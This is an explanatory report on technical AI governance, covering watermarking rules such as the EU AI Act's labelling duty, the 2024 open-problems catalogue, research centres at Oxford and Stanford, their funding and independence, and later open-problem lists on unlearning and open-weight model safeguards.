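# Technical AI governance research between university policy centres and machine learning groups

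## What is technical AI governance, and why does it need both policy scholars and machine learning researchers?

Technical AI governance uses technical analysis and tools to help institutions govern artificial intelligence. People in the field measure the computing power behind AI models, test what the models can do, check developers' claims about them and work out how outsiders can examine them. The work draws on policy scholars and lawyers, who know what a rule is for and how an authority would enforce it, and on machine learning researchers, who know what a computer can measure and how someone might cheat the measurement.

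Watermarks for AI-generated content are a good example of what goes wrong when policymakers set rules before the engineering is ready. A watermark is a signal in a text, image, recording or video that people do not notice but a matching detector program can find. In late May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and caused a dip in financial markets before officials could react. MIT Technology Review's *Why watermarking AI-generated content won't guarantee trust online* (2023) opens with this episode and describes the value of watermarks as unclear.

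Policymakers were less hesitant about watermarking. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies that mentioned it by name, and in its executive order of 30 October 2023 it promised guidance on watermarks from the Department of Commerce. The G7 governments asked companies for similar tools. EU legislators provisionally agreed an AI Act that December. *Generative AI and watermarking*, a European Parliament briefing, said the Act's duties would probably require watermarks, but also warned of "strong technical limitations" in accuracy and robustness. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, made the more basic objection that nobody had written down a threat model describing who would try to defeat the watermarks and how hard that ought to be.

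Later tests supported some of the doubts. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) altered five marked outputs in each of four media as an ordinary user might, by paraphrasing a text, changing a recording's speed or compressing an image. Detectors still found the mark in 19 of 20 altered images and videos, but in only 1 of 20 altered texts and recordings. The exact rates mean little because the sample is tiny and the researchers had to use openly available stand-ins for some commercial products. The text scheme also had almost no margin to lose, since unaltered samples scored between 0.505 and 0.527 against a detection threshold of 0.52. Still, the difference between media matters to a legislator who writes one duty for all four.

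The bills themselves had problems that better watermarks would not fix. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, read 49 American and EU policy documents from 2022 to the start of 2025. Every bill that put the duty on model providers applied it to all of their models' outputs, which is impossible if a court reads the bill literally. A model asked to quote the first sentence of *Moby-Dick* has only one correct answer, which leaves no room for a hidden pattern. Of the 14 bills that required hidden marks, only two mentioned a way to detect them. Seven bills banned the removal of marks, which could make it an offence to compress a photograph or for researchers to test watermarks by attacking them. But Fábrega and colleagues also found questions that engineers cannot settle, such as whether the output of phone cameras and spell-checkers, which use AI constantly, counts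 as AI-generated.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now obliges providers to mark generated content with techniques that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Hamit (2026) reported in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that the obligation took effect on 2 August 2026, that systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of the four requirements. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) tried to turn them into instructions in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but conceded that in most cases no single technique satisfies all four. They therefore ask for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so they ask only for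 a watermark there, and they exempt very short text from that too.

The cut-off for short text is 200 tokens (the words and word-pieces a language model processes), or roughly 150 words. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics, defended the figure in August 2026 by explaining that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. The compliance document thus relies on a statistical fact about word choice. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may rely on their own documented tests, subject to review by the authorities.

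### Definition and functions

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) uses watermarks as an example of a policy idea that the available tools could not yet support. The 33-author paper also supplies the field's common starting definition, "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" work here draws on subjects such as mathematics, engineering and physics, while "AI governance" covers how people and institutions reach decisions about AI, carry them out and enforce them. Law, economics and political science therefore belong to AI governance but fall outside its technical part. Technical work still needs them, because nobody can tell whether a tool supports governance without knowing what the governing institution wants and can do.

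Reuel and colleagues describe three functions:

- **Identifying** where intervention is needed. Researchers who follow advances in AI video generation can predict the risk of deepfakes better, and so give governments a reason to act in time.
- **Informing** the choice between options. A government may have to choose between a registration duty and a disclosure duty, or between rules in advance and court cases afterwards, and the better choice can depend on technical details.
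- **Enhancing** the options themselves. If researchers found a way to test models robustly from the outside, without seeing their internals, independent auditors could do more, and a safety requirement would be easier to enforce.

Their closest parallel is finance, where banks already use specialised software to comply with regulation and supervisors use it to oversee them. *Technical AI Governance*, a statement by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, emphasises the second function, saying that decision-makers often lack the technical information to compare their options.

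### Models, compute and access

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge general collection of data and then fine-tune it on smaller sets, such as records of which answers people prefer. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights determine how the model behaves, so a thief who copies them has the model.

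A system is the product around the model, including its filters, tools and interface. A rule about one may not cover the other. For example, a filter can block a dangerous answer that the model itself can still give.

Compute is the processing power that training or inference uses. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, and the largest training runs use many thousands of chips for weeks. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above such a threshold, but the Trump administration rescinded the order in 2025.

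An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a benchmark is a fixed, scored set of such tests. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of questions across many subjects. Reuel and colleagues point out that answering them well may not indicate understanding. This is a concern about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Red-teaming is a less standardised kind of evaluation, in which people try to make a system misbehave. An audit is broader than any of these. The auditor, preferably someone from outside the company, checks whether a system or its developer meets a stated requirement, and may use evaluations, documents and interviews.

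How much an auditor can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, like any customer. Grey-box access lets the auditor see some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them see all of them, including the weights. Structured access is a compromise that lets researchers study a model under controlled conditions without taking a copy of its weights.

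### The grid of capacities and targets

Reuel and colleagues sort the field's unsolved problems into a grid. The rows are capacities, the things a regulator, auditor or other party needs to be able to do. The columns are targets, the parts of AI development and use those capacities apply to. The entries below are shortened versions of theirs.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
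|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment:** evaluating AI and its effects | Finding problematic data; tracing behaviour back to data | Specifying which chips matter; classifying workloads | Reliable and efficient evaluations; tests of AI agents | Evaluating effects in real use |
| **Access:** interacting with systems and obtaining information | Outside study of datasets with privacy intact | Providing compute for research | Third-party access to models | Access to user logs |
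| **Verification:** checking claims | Verifying training data | Verifying chip location and workloads | Verifying model properties | Verifiable audits; verifying AI-generated content |
| **Security:** preventing theft, tampering and misuse | Preventing extraction of training data | Tamper-resistant hardware; enforcing limits on use | Preventing theft; making models unlearn | Detecting attacks; models that resist modification |
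| **Operationalization:** turning principles and laws into technical requirements | *All targets* | *All targets* | *All targets* | *All targets* |
| **Ecosystem monitoring:** following how AI develops and what it affects | *All targets* | *All targets* | *All targets* | *All targets* |

Watermarks fall under verification as applied to deployment, though the drafters of the European code were also doing operationalization. Such overlaps are common, and Reuel and colleagues do not claim that the capacities they list are separate or that the list is complete.

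Assessing training data is one task that needs both legal and technical expertise. Some material, such as private records, should not be in a training set at all, while other material, such as vaccine disinformation, does harm later through what a model learns from it. A simple pattern search will find social security numbers. Copyright infringement is much harder to detect, because someone has to judge how much similarity is too much and what the developer intends to do with the data, so a programmer needs a lawyer's help to write that filter. A regulator without access to the dataset has to infer its contents from the model's behaviour, and the existing methods for that are not robust. The size of datasets also makes them harder to assess. FineWeb, a public collection of English web text, is 45 terabytes.

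Removing harmful images from a dataset can make them easier to find. The image dataset LAION-5B contains web addresses and descriptions, but not the images themselves. If its maintainers remove the addresses of harmful images, anyone with the old and new versions can compare them to find those addresses. Removing the addresses quietly would avoid this, but the same method would let a developer hide other changes from people who monitor datasets. Computer scientists can describe both risks and perhaps reduce them, but which one a society should accept is a question for law and politics.

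The failure of a US export rule shows plainly why assessing compute matters. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of high-end chips to China by technical specification. Nvidia then sold a chip, the A800, that complied with the rule but could still perform complex AI tasks. It sold very well in China until the government updated the controls a year later. To write a tighter rule, officials need to know how a chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips each affect its use for AI. They also need to know how well a developer could make do with many weaker chips or several distant data centres joined together, since either could get around a rule about single chips. The other open problem in assessing compute is workload classification, which means inferring from a computer's activity whether it is training a model, running one or doing something else. A cloud provider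 would have to do this without prying into its customers' business, and some customers would disguise their work.

### Neighbouring fields

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and safety research more broadly tries to stop them from causing harm. Reuel and colleagues exclude such work unless it also serves governance. For example, training a model to refuse requests for weapons designs is safety research, while developing a test that lets a regulator confirm the refusals is technical AI governance. The distinction depends more on purpose than on method, and it is not sharp. Much of the work in the security row, such as making models resist malicious modification, could also count as safety research.

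Sociotechnical researchers study "society and technology together as one coherent system", a phrase Reuel and colleagues borrow. Researchers in technical AI governance take a narrower, instrumental view and study what technical work can do for governing institutions. Watermarking shows the difference. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built a text watermark but at first decided against releasing it, partly out of concern that it would stigmatise people who write in a second language and use the software for legitimate help. Robustness tests, which can check whether a watermark survives paraphrasing, would not have revealed that problem.

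### Technical fixes and surveillance

Reuel and colleagues warn against techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes alone for complex social problems that are often about values. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems. Many of the tools in their catalogue are speculative, and they don't claim that these can be built. Some of the tools' aims also conflict, since broad access to a model can weaken its security. They accept that even a complete set of technical solutions would not mean AI governance was "solved", and that some problems, such as which countries have a say in international decisions, must be addressed mostly by other means.

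The argument for doing the work anyway is that technical progress should make governance more robust on balance. That seems right for problems like the chip specifications, where the government knew what it wanted but wrote a rule that didn't achieve it. It is less convincing where the goal itself is disputed, as with the meaning of "AI-generated", because a precise tool can then settle the dispute by default in favour of whatever it measures.

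They also warn about dual-use tools, which can serve both good and bad purposes. Hardware that lets an authority see who is training the largest models could also let it spy on individuals who use the same chips for legitimate work. Watermarks and metadata pose a milder form of this risk. Fábrega and colleagues note that who created a piece of content, and when and where, can be sensitive, and a Utah law already requires covered disclosures to name the initial author.

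## Which universities do this work, and who pays for it?

None of the universities compared here has a department of technical AI governance. Each has a centre or research group that raises money and finds projects, while an existing department of computer science, engineering or law employs the professors, decides which students to admit and awards the degrees.

### Oxford

The newest programme belongs to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). Its directors are Robert Trager, a social scientist who specialises in international relations and the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) describes AIGI as "one of the few organisations combining governance expertise with in-house technical capacity".

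The technical programme at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is only partly in-house. AIGI runs it jointly with Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, and lists several professors whose main work lies elsewhere in the university. They include Philip Torr, a professor of engineering science who works on computer vision and machine learning, and Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control. AIGI also has its own technical researchers under Fazl Barez, whom the Oxford Martin School now calls AIGI's technical director. Its eight doctoral affiliates include Ben Bucknall, who jointly led the open-problems paper that gave the field its definition.

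The core of the programme is a set of studentships for the DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Studentship Structure* describes two routes:

- **Direct route.** Applicants propose a project to the Department of Computer Science or the Department of Engineering Science. AIGI matches successful candidates with technical and policy supervisors and supports them throughout the degree. Coursework is optional.
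- **AIMS route.** Applicants go through one of the same two departments to join Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), an existing doctoral training centre. They take a year of advanced technical courses, and AIGI then matches them to a governance project that it considers a priority and helps to supervise it.

AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* advertised one place on the AIMS route, starting in October 2026 with Osborne and Trager as supervisors. The studentship covers fees and a living stipend. The project description cites the open-problems paper and proposes work on verifiable computation for AI training, which would let a developer prove facts about a training run. It also proposes work on ways for outsiders to audit a system without exposing private data. Applicants normally need a very good degree in computer science, engineering, physics, mathematics,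 statistics or a related discipline. They must also show an interest in at least some of the centre's four themes. These are machine learning, robotics and vision, cyber-physical systems, and control and verification, so governance is not included.

Oxford trains engineers to understand policy. A law graduate who wanted to learn machine learning would struggle to qualify, even if the policy half of their application was strong. That may be the right choice, since mathematics is hard to learn late, but it makes each project depend heavily on one supervisor for policy knowledge.

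In 2026 AIGI also began teaching social scientists about AI, on a much smaller scale. Its *Call for Applications* (2026) offered 15 to 20 of them monthly online training in the basics, with no technical background required, and a conference in Oxford set for 8–10 October. Participants can then compete for seed grants and for course buyouts, which pay a university to release someone from teaching. AIGI says it is doing this because political scientists remain "largely absent" from policy conversations on AI. A few months of training may help participants notice when a test of a language model measures the wrong thing, but it won't be enough for them to build such a test themselves.

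The technical programme started with a single grant of £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended it in March 2025 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), the grant was meant to create the programme and support postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

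The grant is worth about £1.06 million a year. In spring 2026 the TSG Lab, an Oxford research group, advertised a postdoctoral post at AIGI at £49,119 to £58,265. At the top of that range, the grant would pay for about 18 researchers, before pensions, overheads and student fees. That is a lot of money for a new academic field, though very little compared with an AI company's budget. If the four years began with the award, the money runs out in 2029, but a student who started in October 2026 has funding until 2030. AIGI must either have set money aside for the last year or expect to raise more.

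### GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford and became an independent non-profit in 2021. It grew out of two small groups, one founded at Yale in 2016 to study the global politics of AI and one at Oxford in 2017. According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the centre in 2018 as their successor. Until it became independent, it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on long-term risks that the university closed in 2024.

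GovAI now trains people through fellowships and visitor programmes. It cannot award doctorates or offer professorships, but it can hire engineers and lawyers without having to place them in a department. Its researchers have published in *International Organization*, a political science journal, and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ben Garfinkel leads it, and its board includes people from academia, philanthropy and policy.

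GovAI has kept ties to Oxford's research community since leaving the university. Its website carries the open-problems paper, which AIMS uses to describe its studentship. The two organisations also share a funder. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) records a grant of $441,613 to GovAI for research and for helping newcomers enter the field. The grant came a month before the Oxford award and followed earlier support in December 2021.

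### Stanford

Stanford's technical AI governance research is part of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), whose directors are two computer scientists and a philosopher. HAI covers subjects from medicine to music, and two of its labs are the most relevant to this field.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), directed by the computer scientist Percy Liang, studies large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It draws on more than ten departments, but its core is technical. Of the nine people pictured as CRFM researchers in Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), eight were computer scientists, engineers or computing students. The ninth, Kevin Klyman, was a master's student in international policy. Even Rishi Bommasani, who led the centre's work on society, was a doctoral student in computer science.

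CRFM's output that year was more varied than its staff. Its researchers built a watermark for language models, the Cybench benchmark of cybersecurity skills, and a safety benchmark that takes its risk categories from regulations and policies. They also launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores leading developers on how much they disclose.

The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) approaches the field from law. Its director, Daniel Ho, is a professor of law and political science. Stanford HAI's *Daniel E. Ho* also lists him as a professor of computer science "by courtesy", a secondary title in a department other than his own. RegLab works with government agencies, and much of its work is AI *for* governance. For example, Ho worked with the city of San Francisco to deploy an AI system for searching statutes. Other work by Ho is clearly technical AI governance.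 In 2024, he and Christopher Manning, who directs Stanford's AI laboratory, helped write a study that tested the reliability of the leading AI tools for legal research.

A student can join CRFM while taking a policy degree, as Klyman did, without meeting a computer science department's admission requirements. Oxford's studentships have stricter entry requirements but guarantee a supervisor from each field.

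| Centre | Who leads it | Where its machine learning expertise comes from | Whom it trains | Who awards the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford AIGI | A social scientist and a machine learning professor | One co-director, its own researchers and professors from other departments | Technical doctoral students; social scientists on a short programme | Computer Science or Engineering Science |
| Stanford CRFM | A computer scientist | Its own faculty and engineers | Mostly computing students, with some from policy | The student's own department |
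| Stanford RegLab | A law and political science professor | Collaboration with computer scientists | State officials, in a one-day course held jointly with HAI | None for that course |
| GovAI | The head of an independent non-profit | Staff and affiliates | Fellows and visitors | None |

Other universities resemble CRFM more than they resemble Oxford. At MIT, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which has its own machine learning expertise and gets legal and policy expertise from co-authors. Mila, the Montreal institute founded by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, is larger. Its core professors hold posts at universities, mainly the Université de Montréal and McGill, which award the degrees. Mila has far more machine learning faculty than AIGI, so the outside expertise it needs is in law and political science.

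Grants can also create joint teams where departments have not. In August 2022 HAI gave one of six large internal grants to a project on foundation models led by Liang. According to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), his co-investigators included Ho, the political theorist Rob Reich, and specialists in vision, robotics and biomedicine. A gift from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Michelle Yee funded the grants. Hoffman also chairs HAI's advisory council.

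### Where Stanford's money comes from

HAI publishes more about its finances than many research centres do. The figures below cover all its work, not only AI governance. The total for 2021–22 includes $3.2 million of cloud computing credits.

| | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $64.9m | $39.1m | $36.2m |
| Gifts and other income | $56.8m | $31.9m | $30.3m |
| Endowment payouts | $2.3m | $4.5m | $4.6m |
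| Sponsored research | $2.6m | $2.7m | $1.4m |
| HAI's own research grants to faculty | $11.1m | $10.4m | $5.7m |

Gifts and other income made up more than four-fifths of the total in each of these years. This category combines private donors with companies, because Stanford HAI's largest corporate members also pay through gifts, so the table doesn't show how much companies contribute. But HAI reports that it secured $22 million for research and collaborations through its industry programmes in 2024–25.

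The last row of the table suggests the balance is shifting. HAI's own grant programmes shrank by almost half between 2023–24 and 2024–25, yet its total spending on research rose from about $10.5 million to $12.6 million. Much more of the research money must have reached faculty by other routes. HAI says it funded more than 50 new projects through its industry affiliate programme that year, in areas such as financial technology, insurance and marketing. A large part of the difference probably went to these projects, though the accounts are not detailed enough to prove it.

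HAI absorbed the Stanford AI Lab in 2024–25 and announced that it would merge with Stanford Data Science the following year. CRFM and RegLab will then be part of an even broader organisation, in which AI governance will compete with more subjects for the same gifts.

### Do funders shape the questions?

Funders can influence which questions researchers study without interfering with the results. Companies may pay for work on their own problems, and researchers who want a grant renewed may avoid questions that would embarrass the donor. A philanthropist with strong views on which risks matter most can also shape what a small field studies, even with good intentions.

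A founding corporate member of Stanford HAI commits $5 million a year for three years, according to HAI's *Founding Members Program*. In return it receives, among other benefits, an $800,000 "wallet" to spend on HAI-related research that matches its "priorities and corporate agendas", or on membership of other Stanford programmes. The founding members are Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, IBM and Wells Fargo. In its 2025 brochure for companies, HAI also offers projects aligned with members' "biggest R&D challenges".

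The wallet is only 16% of the fee, and HAI spends the rest on its own priorities, but that 16% does give the payer a say over topics. In 2023–24, for instance, an industry collaboration added financial scenarios to HELM, the evaluation suite CRFM uses to compare language models. Testing whether a model understands finance is reasonable, but this public benchmark covers finance partly because someone was willing to pay for it, while researchers have to wait for a grant to add subjects with no rich industry behind them.

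Other Stanford programmes set different terms for sponsors. Corporate members of the Stanford AI Lab give $250,000 a year with no restriction on its use. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program* charges up to $300,000 a year for closer contact with two research themes and support for a named project or scholar. The centre still shares all results with the public and releases its software as open source. HAI points to the university's policy of openness in research and to its own statements on independence and fundraising. Such rules protect well against sponsors suppressing findings, but much less against sponsors influencing research by choosing the topic.

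CRFM also depends on AI companies in a more practical way. It lists Google, HAI and two philanthropic organisations, the McGovern Foundation and Schmidt Futures, as supporters. It also thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and others for credits to query their models, and Google, Microsoft and Together for compute. In 2024–25 CRFM tested 78 language models on five safety datasets, as well as dozens of models that handle images or sound. Querying commercial models at that scale costs money, and it is awkward to pay for it with free credits from the companies whose models are being tested.

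The best reply to the charge is that researchers have often criticised their sponsors:

- CRFM's first transparency index, in October 2023, found what HAI called "an alarming lack of transparency" among major developers.
- Researchers at CRFM also helped to show that none of the leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test their models. An outsider who found a flaw could thus face a closed account or a legal threat.
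- Earlier, Liang used cloud credits from Microsoft to study whether widespread reliance on the same models produces the same harmful outcomes for the same people. HAI, not Microsoft, decided who received the credits.

These cases make it hard to argue that company money dictates conclusions. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't influence which questions researchers ask. Companies can respond to a poor transparency score by publishing more information, and several did before the 2024 edition, which found considerable improvement. Asking whether sponsors should be allowed to sell a product at all would be a harder test of a centre's independence.

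### Employees as authors

The sponsors of the first Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw), which brought lawyers and computer scientists together in Honolulu in July 2023, also employed many of its participants. They included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Schmidt Futures and Cornell Law School. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists 35 authors with their affiliations. Fourteen worked at least partly for a company that develops AI, and 13 of those worked for one of the four AI companies that sponsored the event. Three of the four main authors listed both Google and a university.

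The workshop dealt mainly with intellectual property and privacy, and AI developers were already facing lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues deliberately left the legal details of those cases and policy proposals for regulators out of the report. These omissions fit the stated aim of a shared vocabulary and research agenda, though a sceptic will see the sponsors' influence in them. It would also have been difficult to get people from OpenAI and from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to put their names to one document that took sides. The report states that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim in it.

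Excluding company researchers would mean losing their knowledge of how the systems work, which they often cannot publish in any other way. Disclosure is a better remedy. The GenLaw report discloses affiliations, so a reader can count them and discount the conclusions accordingly. But the reader can't tell which topics the group left off the agenda because the employees in the room could not discuss them.

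### Dependence on one philanthropist

Philanthropic money raises the question in a different form, because a foundation has no product to protect. Open Philanthropy lists both the Oxford and the GovAI grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Together they come to almost $5.9 million in two months. GovAI focuses mainly on threats to security from general-purpose AI, including more extreme risks in the future, which fits that heading closely. It also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy.

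A close fit between research and a funder's concerns doesn't prove that the funder chose the focus. Foundations look for people who already share their concerns, and GovAI published its first research agenda in 2018. The open-problems paper raised the Oxford programme's questions in 2024, before the programme received its grant in March 2025. The paper's list, from chip specifications to user logs, also goes well beyond catastrophic risk.

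Open Philanthropy was already supporting GovAI in 2021, three years before that paper appeared on GovAI's website. It therefore supported an organisation that helped to set out the field's questions, and then a university programme to train people to answer them. That is a lot of influence for one donor, though I would not call it capture.

Nobody seems to have compared the technical AI governance projects that researchers wanted to do with those that were funded, which would be needed to settle how independent the researchers are of their funders. Until someone does, the number of funders is a reasonable proxy for independence. HAI can lose a corporate member and continue its work, but if Open Philanthropy's successor changed its priorities in 2029, Oxford would have to find about a million pounds a year elsewhere.

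## How do open-problem papers organise research across universities?

In an open-problems paper, authors from several fields agree on a list of unsolved problems. Technical researchers can use the list to find questions that matter to policy, and funders can use it to find projects to fund. The format suits a field without its own departments, because a computer scientist at Stanford and a policy researcher in Berlin can each contribute a few pages without sharing a laboratory, a grant or an employer.

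Listing a field's open problems is an old idea. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the mathematician David Hilbert, who published a famous list of unsolved problems in 1900. Hilbert wrote his list alone, however, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether someone has proved a theorem. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some of their problems may have no final solution, only better and worse ways of managing them.

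### The 2024 catalogue

Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall, then at GovAI, led the paper that gave technical AI governance its usual definition. Of its 33 authors, roughly 20 worked or studied at universities, with Stanford and Oxford the largest groups. Nine or ten came from non-profit research organisations such as GovAI, and about four from companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Several authors had two affiliations, so the totals vary slightly with the counting method. Unlike the GenLaw report, the paper had no authors who listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as an employer.

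The paper's grid of capacities and targets also helps readers look for new problems, because they can take one capacity and go through the targets in turn. A grid is less useful for problems that fit none of its rows, such as an agency that has the right tool but no staff who can use it.

Few people will read the whole catalogue, so the team added aids for different readers. A table matches the problems to technical backgrounds, so that a cryptography specialist, for example, can find a useful question without first learning how AI policy works. An appendix contains a policy brief for officials. The team also put the questions and related resources in an online repository. These aids suit the stated audience of technical researchers and research funders.

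In a note on the first page, Reuel and colleagues state that, given the paper's scope, authorship does not entail endorsement of the whole paper, except for Reuel and Bucknall themselves. This rule is practical because hardly anyone can judge every claim in so broad a document, and requiring full agreement would have driven contributors away or reduced the paper to what everyone could accept.

But it also makes the long author list weaker evidence than it looks. A summary from the think tank interface, where one co-author works, presents the paper by Reuel and colleagues as the work of "over 30 leading experts". Only two of them vouch for the whole paper, and a reader can't tell which of the others would defend a particular problem.

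Ecologists have tried a stricter procedure. For *One hundred research questions in conservation physiology for generating actionable evidence*, the organisers posted a nearly final list on an open forum and gave every author two weeks to approve, reject or revise each question. They then changed the wording to meet the main concerns. Each question therefore had clearer support from the authors than any single entry in the AI catalogue, although they probably paid less attention to questions outside their expertise. The ecologists refused to rank the questions because priorities differ between regions, species and the people involved. The AI catalogue has no ranking either, which makes it harder for a funder with a small budget to choose projects.

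### What became of the listed problems

One of the listed problems, verifiable audits, soon attracted a Cambridge group from outside the author team. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address the problem that developers don't want to give auditors their model weights, and auditors don't want to reveal their test questions because developers could use them to cheat. In their system, both sides load their material in encrypted form into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner cannot look into. The enclave runs the test and signs the result, and users can later check that they are talking to the same model. The prototype worked, but it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip.

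Schnabl and colleagues cite the catalogue as a source for the problem they address and for the claim that decision-makers lack the technical information to judge auditing tools. These citations are good evidence that the catalogue helped them explain why their work matters, but weaker evidence that it caused the work. They also cite a project in which OpenMined, a non-profit, used secure enclaves to evaluate AI in 2023, a year before the catalogue appeared. OpenMined's founder, Andrew Trask, co-wrote the catalogue, which seems to have publicised research he had already begun.

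The Oxford studentship is a clearer case of influence, since whoever wins it will spend four years on questions from the catalogue. Trager, who co-wrote the catalogue, is due to help supervise the student. A list probably has the most effect when the people who wrote it also control posts and grants.

Other problems have drawn much less work. The catalogue includes the question of how to evaluate the effects of AI in real use, and *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) identifies foreign policy as a setting that researchers have neglected. It describes progress in technical AI governance as rapid but "uneven". The study started from 93,684 records of work published between 2018 and April 2026. The team searched titles and abstracts for records that combined AI with terms from technical governance and statecraft, then assessed the 1,370 most promising. They also checked 500 records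 that the search would have rejected, to see what it was missing. A search like this can still miss relevant work that uses other words, and it cannot find tests that a foreign ministry does not publish.

Nobody seems to have checked what researchers have done about each problem in the 2024 catalogue. Conservation scientists were also slow to do this kind of review. In 2008, scientists listed 100 priority questions for protecting global biodiversity. Almost a decade later, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues noted in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* that no one had published a study of the field's progress. They used a questionnaire and a literature review to judge how relevant each question was and how much effort had gone into it, and found several that experts thought important but few review articles had covered. A funder could commission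 the same exercise for AI governance now, at a small fraction of the cost of the Oxford programme.

### Later lists

The 2024 catalogue covered the whole field, and several of the same people later wrote narrower lists. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) expands on one entry in the catalogue's grid, machine unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge or behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose weights anyone can download. Ziosi and colleagues, led from Oxford's AIGI, addressed the procedures companies use to manage the risks of frontier AI.

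| | Unlearning | Open-weight models | Frontier risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Review of existing techniques and tests, with an argument about their limits | Comparison of four earlier reports, narrowed to machine learning safeguards | Literature review for each stage of a standard risk management process |
| **Authors** | 19, nearly all at universities and eight of them at Oxford | 22, of whom 12 list a university, five only a non-profit, three only the UK AI Security Institute and two only a company | A team from more than a dozen universities, non-profits and other organisations |
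| **Purpose** | To show where unlearning cannot be the whole answer | To develop safeguards that still work after release | To show companies, regulators, standards bodies and researchers which problems are theirs |

Besides listing open problems, Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning works best for privacy, where someone asks a company to remove specific records about them and the company can at least identify what to remove. Dangerous capabilities are harder to remove because they aren't stored in any one place. A model that has lost its knowledge of how to break into computers may rebuild it from ordinary programming knowledge, which nobody wants to delete. Removing knowledge of security flaws could also stop a model from detecting and avoiding them. And a small amount of further training, sometimes on harmless and unrelated text, can restore the lost knowledge.

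Data protection law assumes that a company has either deleted something or not, but the available tests can only give a probability that a model has lost it. An engineer might not know what the law assumes, and a lawyer might not know the limits of the tests, which is a good reason to have both on one author list. However, according to a footnote, the main contributors are the people in the first and last rows of names, all of them technical researchers or close to it, and not Trager and Bucknall, who are listed in the middle.

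Casper and colleagues are stricter about what counts as a problem. They began with four earlier reports on managing the risks of open-weight models, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They kept only safeguards that use machine learning methods, apply to open-weight models and cannot be trivially switched off. A filter for harmful answers fails the last test, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter. Sixteen problems remained, spread over five stages from choosing training data to monitoring models after release.

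The first of these is a good entry because its question is specific enough for a doctoral student to start work on immediately, unlike a broad goal such as making open models safe. If knowledge is hard to remove after training, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. Two studies found that such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons, but another found it ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used to remove it, so outsiders can't easily explain the difference. Casper and colleagues therefore ask which kinds of harm filtering can prevent. They suggest that it works better for whole areas of science than for general tendencies such as rudeness.

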